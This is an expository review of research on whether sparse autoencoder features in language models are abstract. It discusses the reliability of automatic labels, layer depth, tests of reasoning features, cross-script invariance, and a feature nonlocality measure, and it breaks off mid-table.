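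Neither test is good at catching labels that are too abstract. The inactive texts in a detection test are a random sample, and few random texts are about eternity, so a judge who has only the label "eternal states" can fairly easily pick out the texts containing "forever". Fuzzing is somewhat stricter, because the judge has to recognize the right token. Kim and colleagues treat a high detection score with a low fuzzing score as a sign that the labeller understood the context but missed a pattern in the tokens. But a judge with this label would expect "forever" to be marked more than any other word, so the label could pass fuzzing too.

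A high score for a label doesn't show that the network has learned any concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for the trained and random models' features got similar fuzzing scores. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which are easy to describe accurately. So a label can score well because its feature isn't abstract.

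He and colleagues used a harder test. They had a language model write new texts from each label and measured how often these texts activated the feature. The results below are for two layers in each of three models.

| Source of the labels | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 16–38% |
| GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–56% |
| A labeller that the team trained for the purpose | 27–58% |

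The team trained its own labeller by rewarding it when texts based on its labels activated the feature. In the team's examples, the labels became narrower as they improved. One began as "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts based on it activated the feature. It ended as the opening and closing tags for superscript, and all the texts based on that version did. If this is typical, an automatic label may sound general because it is inaccurate. But the team chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often that happens.

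Single-word features are a rare case in which labels can be checked against a known answer. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified these features from each feature's 20 strongest activations. One complete word had to account for at least 60 percent of the 20, and the second-strongest activation had to be at least 30 percent below the strongest. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, 364 features met these conditions. The label contained the word for 64 percent of them, compared with 8 percent of other features. Labels therefore help identify token-level features. Some of the labels that omitted the word may still have described it accurately, and some of the features may have responded to other words as well. Under a stricter definition of a single-word feature, 81 percent of the labels contained the word.

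Labels are also not very reliable in the psychometric sense. According to Kim and colleagues, different labellers often contradict each other about the same feature. Meng and colleagues trained models to label features from their directions, without seeing any texts. The best-performing model's labels agreed with quality-filtered Neuronpedia labels on only 52 percent of a sample of 1,000 features. Some of the disagreement surely comes from the new model's errors. Even identical labels wouldn't guarantee similar features, as Lin and colleagues' four features for uncertainty or possibility showed.

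A label may describe only part of a feature's behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), labels scored significantly lower on random pieces of text than on a mixture that included the strongest activations. A label that sounds abstract may fit only the strongest activations, or only the weaker ones.

### Would a language model rate abstractness as people do?

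If all labels were accurate, researchers could ask a language model to rate them for concreteness, as people rate words. This would only make sense if language models understood abstract concepts in roughly the way people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this on 21 models by repeating three psychology experiments first done with people.

In the first experiment, the models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a painting or a feeling of awe. The team sorted the answers into four categories: perception and action, internal states and emotion, social life, and verbal association. For each category, they correlated the models' use with people's use across the nouns. The best model had an average correlation of about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would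 be expected to reach about 0.97. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. The second experiment used different words and categories, and the best correlation was almost the same.

In the third experiment, the models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns was related to 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, not far below the human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both the first and third experiments, the models reached 78 percent of the human ceiling when they gave ratings and only 32 percent when they listed properties.

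The study didn't look at feature labels, but writing a label is more like listing properties than giving ratings. "Lasting, enduring, eternal states" reads like a list of verbal associations with "forever". If researchers want to know how concrete something is, they should ask the model for a rating on a defined scale instead of judging by the vocabulary of its description, although the description could still be wrong.

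Chlapanis and colleagues also searched two Gemma 3 models for SAE features whose activations correlate with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, and some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. The match was weaker for space, quantity and time. The team calls the results exploratory, and picking the best match from many candidates makes high correlations easier to find. Still, the results suggest that a language model's activations contain information about what people perceive, so it may be possible to measure something like concreteness inside a network. But the features also responded to words outside their dimension, so a feature that tracks ratings of emotion, for example, is not necessarily a feature for emotion.

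### Ten abstract terms and ten concrete ones

Another approach is to give a model abstract and concrete words and compare the features that activate. An independent researcher tried this on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and described the results in two posts on an online forum. The ten abstract terms included "censorship", "privacy" and "inequality", and the ten concrete ones included "limestone", "volcano" and "blood". The features came from a layer 15 dictionary of about 16,000.

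The researcher measured overlap by dividing the number of features active on both groups by the number active on at least one. If each group activated 100 features and 20 of those were active on both, the overlap would be 20/180, or 0.11.

| Text | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.059 |
| Average over five prompt frames, including the original | 0.169 |
| The term alone | 0.154 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

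The original prompts mentioned "the debate over" each abstract term and "one of the components of" each concrete one, so the two groups differed in wording as well as in terms. The other four frames, such as "Tell me about limestone", used the same wording for both groups, and the overlap was about 0.17 to 0.24. The original wording had therefore exaggerated the separation but did not cause all of it. The groups overlapped much more in Wikipedia sentences, but the researcher also measured activations at a different place in the text, so the comparison is less exact.

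Seventy-five features consistently favoured one group, meaning that they were at least twice as active on it as on the other in four or more of the five frames. Of the 75, 57 favoured the concrete terms and 18 the abstract ones. The researcher suggests that a model represents physical things similarly across contexts, whereas its representation of an abstract idea depends more on the surrounding words. All 75 features were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, but the researcher didn't check whether they still favoured the same group.

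About 30 percent of the persistent features seemed to be artefacts of the word list. For example, one responded to the letter m, which occurs in several of the concrete terms. The difference in topic is probably a larger problem. Most of the abstract terms that the posts mention come from politics and most of the concrete ones from natural science, so the features might have separated topics rather than levels of abstraction. Several of their labels are topics, such as mineralogy and astronomy for the concrete terms and gender and culture for the abstract ones. A fairer test would include concrete political terms such as "ballot box" and abstract scientific ones such as "entropy".

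The researcher also compared other kinds of prompts. Positive and negative prompts had an overlap of almost 0.3, as did animate and inanimate ones, which is more than abstract and concrete prompts had. But social and non-social prompts had even less overlap than abstract and concrete ones. This is one person's work on one small model, so it is mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. It also concerns features that are active on abstract words, and some of these, such as the one for the letter m, are not abstract.

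In the posts' one result about layers, the abstract and concrete prompts shared nearly half their active features at layer 5 but had mostly separated by layer 9. This fits a popular view of what layers do.

### Why people associate depth with abstraction

The association between a layer's depth and abstraction is older than today's language models. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, compared deep networks to a technique physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales. On this account, early layers detect low-level features and later layers combine them into more abstract ones. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) explains that in such descriptions "abstract" is usually relative, so that shapes and faces are abstract compared with pixel values. It also calls how to quantify abstraction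 in deep networks an outstanding question.

In research on images, "abstract" mostly meant far from the raw input, so later layers are abstract almost by definition. A face counts as abstract in this sense, though psychologists would hardly call it that. The claim about language models is stronger. As Bogdan (2025) summarizes it in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, early layers process syntax, middle layers begin to handle meaning, and later layers integrate information more broadly. Bogdan suspects that researchers borrowed this picture from other kinds of network, and notes that most layer-by-layer studies of language used older models.

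### Complexity is something else

If later layers build on earlier ones, perhaps abstract features are simply those that take the most computation. Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured this in ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. They took 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer and tested how early in the network a simple linear readout could recover each one. They defined a feature's complexity as

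$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}(f_\ell(x) \to z)$$

where $x$ is an image, $z$ is the feature's activation, $f_\ell(x)$ is the network's activations at layer $\ell$, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the amount of information about $z$ that the readout can extract from them. A feature has low complexity if the readout can recover it from the early layers onwards, and high complexity if it can do so only near the end.

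The simplest features included the colours of grass and sky, straight lines and watermarks. The most complex groups were whiskers and insect legs, so a feature can be complex even when it represents something concrete. Whiskers and insect legs may take a lot of computation to detect because they are thin and come in many shapes.

The study also reveals a problem with using a feature's layer as a measure, because the layer only sets an upper limit on the computation that went into the feature. All 10,000 features came from the same layer, including those for plain colours. The network has residual connections, which let information skip intermediate steps, so simple features can reach the end of the network. Language models have these connections too. A feature from a late layer may therefore have existed in much the same form since the beginning.

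### What layers do in language models

Bogdan tested the usual account by training classifiers to read various facts from the activations at each layer. The first experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and short texts such as "An apple". The classifiers worked best at layers 2 to 7 for everyday properties of an object, such as whether it is edible. They worked best at layers 8 to 12 for relations between two things, such as a church and an organ, and at layers 10 to 15 for analogies between two pairs. This is roughly the order the usual account predicts.

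The information about single objects declined after its early peak but rose again in the last few layers. Bogdan suggests that the model becomes less abstract there because it has to choose a specific next word. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the curve, and the experiment didn't measure abstraction separately. The results for grammar were also mixed. The difference between past, present and future tense was clearest at layers 3 to 5, while the difference between simple and perfect tenses kept getting clearer until layer 14 and remained clear in all later layers.

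In another experiment, Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the original text and looked for the same facts at the end of the filler. They were still there, but the peaks had moved to later layers. So later layers can hold a narrow fact about two objects because the text mentioned them much earlier, even though the fact is no more abstract than before. Contextual reach has the same problem as depth, since information can come from far back in a text without being general or conceptual.

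A larger model deviated further from the usual account. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies were clearest around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33, and less clear in between. Bogdan considers several explanations, including two partly overlapping hierarchies, one for the sentence and one for the wider text. If there are two such hierarchies, features from neighbouring layers could be at very different stages of processing.

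Heap and colleagues provide better evidence that depth matters on average. For each feature, they took the texts that activated it most and computed the entropy of its activation across different tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread over more of them. This entropy increased from layer to layer in trained models but not in models with random weights. The random models had just as many layers, so training made the later features less tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues caution that entropy does not directly measure abstractness, and they call for measures that do. For example, a feature that activates on any of twenty unrelated words would have high entropy without being abstract.

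Even the simplest features don't always appear in the same layers. Cho and colleagues found 91 percent of GPT-2 Small's single-word features in layer 0, the first layer, but in Gemma models such features were spread over layers 0 to 4. They also compared features' directions with the model's representations of individual words, and this second method revealed single-word features throughout the network. Removing such a feature usually made the model less likely to produce the corresponding word, and in Gemma-2-2B the effect was much larger in late layers than in early ones. Late layers may contain word-level features because the model is about to produce a word.

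The same depth may also correspond to different levels of abstraction in different networks. In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue that depth can't produce truly abstract representations without broad training data. They derive a theoretical model of a fully abstract representation, which stays the same as the range of data it has to cover widens. In their experiments, real networks came closer to this model as they became deeper and as their training data became broader. The experiments used deep belief networks and autoencoders, which are much simpler than current language models. Still, if the argument holds, layer numbers lack measurement invariance, because layer 12 of a model trained only on legal contracts may be less abstract than layer 12 of an otherwise identical model trained on the whole internet.

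### When labels and layers agree

An abstract label on a middle-layer feature may be stronger evidence of abstraction than the label or the layer alone, but only if the two are independent. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label features in an Alibaba model. Their prompt told the labeller to expect surface patterns in shallow layers, abstract ones in the middle and features related to output in deep layers. This does little harm in their study, which is about how the model divides work between its parts. But anyone who used the labels to test whether middle layers are more abstract would partly be measuring what the prompt told the labeller to expect.

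The quality of labels can also vary with depth. When He and colleagues tested their labeller on five layers of Gemma-2-9B, it did best at 30 percent of the way through the network and noticeably worse at 50 percent. Near the end, its labels still described what activated a feature but were poor predictors of the feature's effect on the output. A difference between two layers' labels could therefore reflect a difference in the features or in the labeller's accuracy.

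Researchers could still use labels to compare layers if they checked a random sample from each layer by hand and corrected for the errors they found. This would give a usable estimate of, for example, how many features in a layer respond to a single word. They can say without any such correction that features from later layers of trained language models are, on average, less tied to particular tokens. But Lin and colleagues found that contextual reach stops rising halfway through Gemma-2-2B, which is a reason not to extend this claim to every sense of abstraction or to the whole network.

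Neither a feature's label nor its layer is enough to show how abstract it is. In GPT-2 Small, 91 percent of single-word features are in layer 0, but they make up only about 1.4 percent of that layer's features, so being in layer 0 is weak evidence that a feature is a single-word feature. A label is more specific, and it can be used to design a test. For example, to find out whether the "eternal states" feature stands for an idea or a word, one can check whether it activates on sentences about marriage vows, radioactive waste and the afterlife that never use the word "forever".

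## Does a feature respond to a meaning or to particular words?

A feature can lack surface invariance in two ways. Testing the "eternal states" feature on sentences about eternity that don't use the word "forever" could reveal false negatives, where the feature stays inactive although the meaning is present. The feature might also produce false positives by activating when the meaning is absent, as in "I've been waiting forever for this bus". Researchers have to test for both, because a feature that activates only on "till death do us part" would produce few false positives but many false negatives.

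### Looking for reasoning features

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering a question. To find the features behind this reasoning, several research groups have compared texts with and without such steps and picked the features whose activations differ most. But written-out reasoning also uses words like "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so a feature for one of those words would easily be picked too.

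Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features found in this way against three criteria, all of which a genuine reasoning feature has to meet. Reasoning specificity means the feature activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. Non-spurious correlation means it doesn't activate on other text just because phrases such as "therefore" appear there. Semantic invariance means it stays stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but preserves the reasoning.

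The team used the criterion of specificity to choose candidates. It took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from a reasoning corpus, consisting of either hard mathematics problems or general questions with worked answers, and 1,000 from ordinary web text. For each passage it recorded a feature's highest activation, and then it computed the effect size known as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

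Here $d$ is the difference between the feature's average activations on the two corpora, divided by their pooled standard deviation, $s$. Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates in each of 14 main configurations, which combined a model, a layer and a reasoning corpus. The candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they do separate reasoning text from other text.

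The choice of corpus, however, strongly affected which features were chosen. In six layers of two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidate features chosen with mathematics problems were also among the 100 chosen with general questions. A method that detected reasoning as such should have found more overlap, although mathematics may need different features from everyday reasoning.

### Inserting a few words

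Token injection tests for false positives. For each candidate, the team found the tokens on which the feature was most active on average and inserted three of them into passages of web text, either at the start, scattered, or in place of random words. It also inserted sequences of two or three tokens, for eight strategies in all. It then compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the strategy that had the largest effect.

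These are the results for candidates chosen with the mathematics corpus in three of the models:

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 | 66 | 46 | 2 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14 | 19 | 36 |
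| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 11 | 23 | 44 |

The paper reports that across 22 configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of candidates activate after a few tokens are inserted, but that range comes from only the 14 main configurations. In the other eight, which include more models and other ways of ranking candidates, the range is 43 to 96 percent.

These figures combine the top three classes, and the lowest of the three requires an effect of only 0.2. That means the average activation rose by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too little to say that the tokens switched the feature on. If we count only large effects, the share is 23 to 66 percent in the main configurations and 1 to 8 percent in the two Gemma 2 models. So a few words are enough to activate many of the candidates in Gemma 3 but hardly any in Gemma 2.

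The insertions may also activate the candidate features more weakly than they appear to. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the candidates' mean activation rose from 417 to 550, almost the same as the 558 they reached on real reasoning text. But a few very active features can dominate a mean. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

The counts are reproducible. Lin and colleagues reran the whole procedure on the DeepSeek model and got 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, compared with the original 46, 12, 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the procedure is reliable for a group of features, but weaker evidence for individual features, because Ma and colleagues didn't publish results for each one and the totals could be similar even if some features had swapped classes.

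A feature that a few words can activate isn't necessarily specific to a single word. Cho and colleagues' prevalence figures imply only about 77 single-word features among the 426,000 in their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. Most of the features that token injection identifies probably respond to a family of words or to a style.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features respond to patterns that three inserted tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages that most activated a feature, and it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had activated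 the feature.

A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and usually needed only one or two rounds. None of the features examined, 248 in the main configurations and 126 in the others, met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

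One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a passage about multiplying 63 by 400 in two steps and on instructions for packing china, in which the writer wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". It was inactive on a paraphrase about using patterns to simplify multiplication. Gemini's explanation, that the feature detects language about handling things one at a time, fits all three texts.

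However, some of the published counterexamples depend on a narrow idea of reasoning. Working out what to do first to get china home unbroken can fairly be read as practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also change more than the wording. In one original, the writer looks at the numbers in a problem about Jane's stickers and works out that the right operation must be subtraction. The paraphrase keeps the facts but only states that subtracting gives the answer, so a feature that tracked deliberation should be less active on it. These examples come from a single configuration and may not be typical, but Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict, so a mistaken idea of reasoning could affect both.

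The procedure also lacks a positive control. Ma and colleagues don't report testing a feature for an undisputed concept, such as dogs, by giving a capable language model up to fifty attempts at each kind of counterexample. If such features always failed too, a score of zero out of 374 would be little evidence about reasoning in particular.

Lin and colleagues added a useful control to their own paraphrase test. A feature might survive a paraphrase only because the paraphrase reuses some of the original words. They therefore also shuffled the original's tokens, which keeps the words and destroys the meaning. For each version they computed how much of the activation remained:

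$$R = \frac{z_{\text{version}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation on each text. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on the original, 2 on an unrelated text, 8 on the paraphrase and 4 on the shuffled tokens. After subtracting the activation on the unrelated text, the feature retains 0.75 of its activation under paraphrase and 0.25 under shuffling, so its score is the difference, 0.5. A negative score means the feature depends more on the words than on the meaning. Across 96 features, the median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one, so features less affected by inserted words tend to be more robust to paraphrase. This score is better suited to measuring abstraction than a verdict of genuine or not genuine, because it allows for degrees.

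### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. In their model, the activations on a piece of reasoning are

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a cue that appears in every piece of reasoning, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and $b$ sets its strength. All $k$ directions are perpendicular to one another. The encoder has to describe $\mathbf{h}$ with one number $z_i$ per direction while making this quantity as small as possible:

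$$\Big\|\mathbf{h} - \sum_i z_i \mathbf{v}_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

This is the same trade-off between reconstruction and activity as in SAE training. Because the directions are perpendicular, the best value of each number doesn't depend on the others. It is the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along that direction, shrunk towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the component was smaller than that to begin with. The cue has all its strength in one component, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied content is divided among $k-1$ components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. When there are enough of them, almost all are smaller than $\lambda/2$ and disappear. The theorem limits how much of the varied content survives on average:

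$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Since $u^2/2$ equals $(k-1)\lambda^2/8b^2$, the surviving content shrinks exponentially in $(k-1)\lambda^2$ for a given $b$. For example, if $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue keeps 56 percent of its squared strength for any $k$. The varied content keeps about 42 percent when spread over four directions, but only about 0.2 percent over a hundred.

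The mathematics is sound, but the model leaves out a lot. It gives the encoder a fixed set of perpendicular directions, while a real SAE learns its directions and has many more of them than the activations have dimensions. The model also treats the content of reasoning as unstructured noise. But if reasoning comes in recurring types, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, an SAE could learn a feature for each type. Many current SAEs don't use this penalty, though Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. They present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

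The theorem shows that a sparsity penalty favours what is stable and one-dimensional over what is varied and high-dimensional, which is not the same as favouring words over meanings. A word is a natural example of a stable cue, but if a model had a single direction for "this text is working something out", the theorem would predict that an SAE keeps that too. Whether models have such a direction is an empirical question.

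### Could a real reasoning feature pass?

Words typical of reasoning are some evidence that reasoning will follow, so a feature that represents this expectation should become more active when "wait, let me check" appears in the middle of a hotel description. One could distinguish it from a feature for the word "wait" by checking whether the activation fades when the text returns to describing the hotel. Token injection can't show this because it uses only the highest activation in each passage, so a brief spike counts as much as a sustained rise.

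Reasoning might also be spread over many features. Suppose one feature responds to checking a result, another to considering an alternative and a third to drawing a conclusion. Each would be inactive on a lot of reasoning, so none would track reasoning well alone, though together they might. Ma and colleagues say that their results rule out neither this possibility nor features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. If models represent reasoning this way, they could have an abstract representation of it without any single feature being abstract.

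These objections weaken the claim that SAEs contain no reasoning features, but Ma and colleagues don't make that claim. The objections also don't justify calling a feature a reasoning feature merely because it is more active on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues recommend treating such a difference as a hypothesis to test, and the same advice applies to any other abstract label.

### Changing the language or the script

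Paraphrases usually keep some of the original words. Translation can replace all of them but may slightly change the meaning. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The sentence stays the same, but Gemma models split the two versions into completely different tokens.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the sets of features active at the end of two texts. It uses 30 sentences and measures overlap with the same ratio as the forum posts on abstract and concrete terms. Averaged over five Gemma 3 models, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, about 0.54 for a paraphrase in the same script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. With so few sentences, the gap between 0.58 and 0.54 could easily be chance.

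In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) repeated the comparison with 300 sentences from news, travel and children's texts, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. The results are averages over all layers of Gemma-3-27B.

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
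| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Meaning as well (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

If each text activates 15 features, an overlap of 0.39 means that they share about eight, and 0.13 means that they share about three or four. So about half the active features stay active when the surface form changes completely. Again, changing the script made less difference than changing the wording, though paraphrasing may also alter the meaning a little, whereas transliteration can't.

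The overlap between English and Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that the features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. By this measure, the most abstract part of a network is well before its final layers.

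A particular feature can be unreliable even when sets of features overlap heavily. Karne also selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content. The next table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
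| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Comparing English and Russian with Serbian is somewhat unfair, because Karne chose features that were already active on the sentence in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and at layer 53 the features failed to activate on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin. Karne attributes this to training data containing much less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script. The pattern fits that explanation, but the study didn't test it by varying the training data.

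The table makes it hard to justify a single score for each layer's surface invariance. Features in layer 53 were more stable than those in layer 16 when the English wording changed, but less stable in Serbian. Which layer is more abstract therefore depends on the type of change, as the relational view of abstraction predicts.

Some features stay active when the meaning of a text changes but not when its language does. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used translations of the same sentences into ten languages to find features that respond strongly to one language. A feature for French would be active on a French recipe and a French poem but not on an English translation of either, so it would generalize across a very wide range of texts while responding only to their surface form.

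Stability across languages doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to meaning, either. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) described categories such as "author" in English, translated the descriptions into French and Chinese, and kept only the features active in both English and the translation. Similarities calculated from these features matched known correspondences between categories better than similarities calculated from all the English features. For short descriptions, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. This suggests that the filter removes some information about language. But for one description of "author", only three features remained after the comparison with Chinese, and their labels referred to the tokens "N" and "Sant" and to numerical outputs.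 The labels may be wrong, or the features may respond to something other than meaning that the two texts had in common.

### Eyes in prose and in drawings

A change of medium is an even harder test. In preliminary results from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) describe a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages. It is also active on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters and on the code for the eyes in a vector drawing. The team had removed every comment that might have identified the drawings as faces.

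This feature seems to avoid both kinds of failure. An @ sign represents an eye in one of the drawings, but it doesn't activate the feature unless the top of a head comes before it. The feature can also be active when the text contains no word for an eye. Features like this one can influence what a model draws. When the researchers steered a more advanced model, Sonnet 4.5, against a feature for smiling, it drew a smiley face with a frown.

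The drawings also show that a feature may be inactive because the model hasn't yet processed enough context, even if the feature isn't shallow. In a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. When the team moved the nose below the eyes in the code, a nose feature appeared. The order makes little or no difference to the finished picture, but a model that processes the code from beginning to end can't identify a circle as a nose until it reaches something else that looks like a face. Researchers who paraphrase a text to test for false negatives should therefore check that the new version doesn't just delay the relevant clue.

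Eyes are concrete, so this feature, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, combines high surface invariance with high concreteness. Many of Ma and colleagues' candidates had the opposite combination, since they seemed to stand for reasoning, which is abstract, and stopped activating when the wording changed. Surface invariance and low concreteness are therefore different properties. They might still be correlated, but we can't tell from these examples, and Tarng and colleagues note that they mostly tested concrete things. A fair comparison would test features for irony or justice across the same languages and media as features for eyes and bridges.

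## How much of the preceding text does a feature depend on?

In the drawing experiments, the nose feature became active only after the model had processed other parts of the face. Lin and colleagues measure this kind of dependence on earlier text with feature nonlocality (FNL), which does not require writing paraphrases or trusting labels. FNL is easy to define, but it is much less clear that it measures abstraction.

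### How to compute feature nonlocality

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Take a text in which feature $a$ is active at position $T$, and let $z_a$ be its activation there. The influence of position $t$ is the squared length of the gradient of $z_a$ with respect to that position's embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$:

$$J_a(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right\|^2$$

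This is large if a slight change to the embedding would change the activation a lot. Dividing each position's influence by the total gives shares that add up to 1, and FNL is the entropy of those shares:

$$p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}, \qquad H_a = -\sum_t p_a(t) \log_2 p_a(t)$$

Lin and colleagues usually average this measure over the 32 texts that activate the feature most strongly. Each text is a 128-token window ending with the token on which the feature is active, so the measure includes that token's own influence.

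Suppose four positions have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes $-0.97 \log_2 0.97$, or about 0.04 bits, and the others contribute about 0.07 bits each, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If 32 positions each have a share of 1/32, the entropy is $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally influential positions, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 32 in the second.

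FNL measures how many positions influence a feature, not how far away they are. A feature that depends entirely on one word a hundred tokens back scores zero, as does one that depends only on the current token. FNL also differs from Heap and colleagues' entropy across tokens. A feature that responds to any of twenty unrelated words would score high on their measure but low on FNL.

### From "Robert" to uncertainty

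The table shows median scores for six features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which Lin and colleagues chose to span the observed range.

| Automatic label, shortened | FNL (bits) | Equivalent number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| People named Robert | 0.98 | 2 |
| Quality, reliability or suitability | 1.50 | 3 |
| The timing of events relative to each other | 3.01 | 8 |
| Relative clauses and additional information | 3.11 | 9 |
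| Conditional language and uncertainty | 5.09 | 34 |
| Competition and achievements | 5.10 | 34 |

The extremes of the order look right, since recognizing a name takes a token or two and recognizing a hesitant writer takes a longer passage. The rest is less convincing. For example, quality is ranked as more concrete than competition, even though competition is something people can watch.

Lin and colleagues also report how much each feature's score varies between texts, so we can check whether Pollock's complaint about averages applies. For most of the features they list, the middle half of the scores spans less than one bit, so a medium score usually does mean medium reach. But all these texts activate the feature strongly, and its weaker activations might depend on more or less context.

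Features with similar dictionary directions also tend to have similar FNL, even when their labels are unrelated. The nearest neighbours of the "Robert" feature include one for smoking and one for the word "once", both of which score below 2 bits. By contrast, two features with the same label, "references to specific individuals or names", score 3.62 and 4.76 bits.

### Does the score stay the same?

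A measure of a feature should give similar results on different texts. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by FNL separately on Wikipedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlations between pairs of these corpora ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. The average correlation over the three pairs was lower in the other two models.

| Model | Layer | Agreement between corpora | Ceiling | Corrected agreement |
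|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| | 12 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| | 20 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
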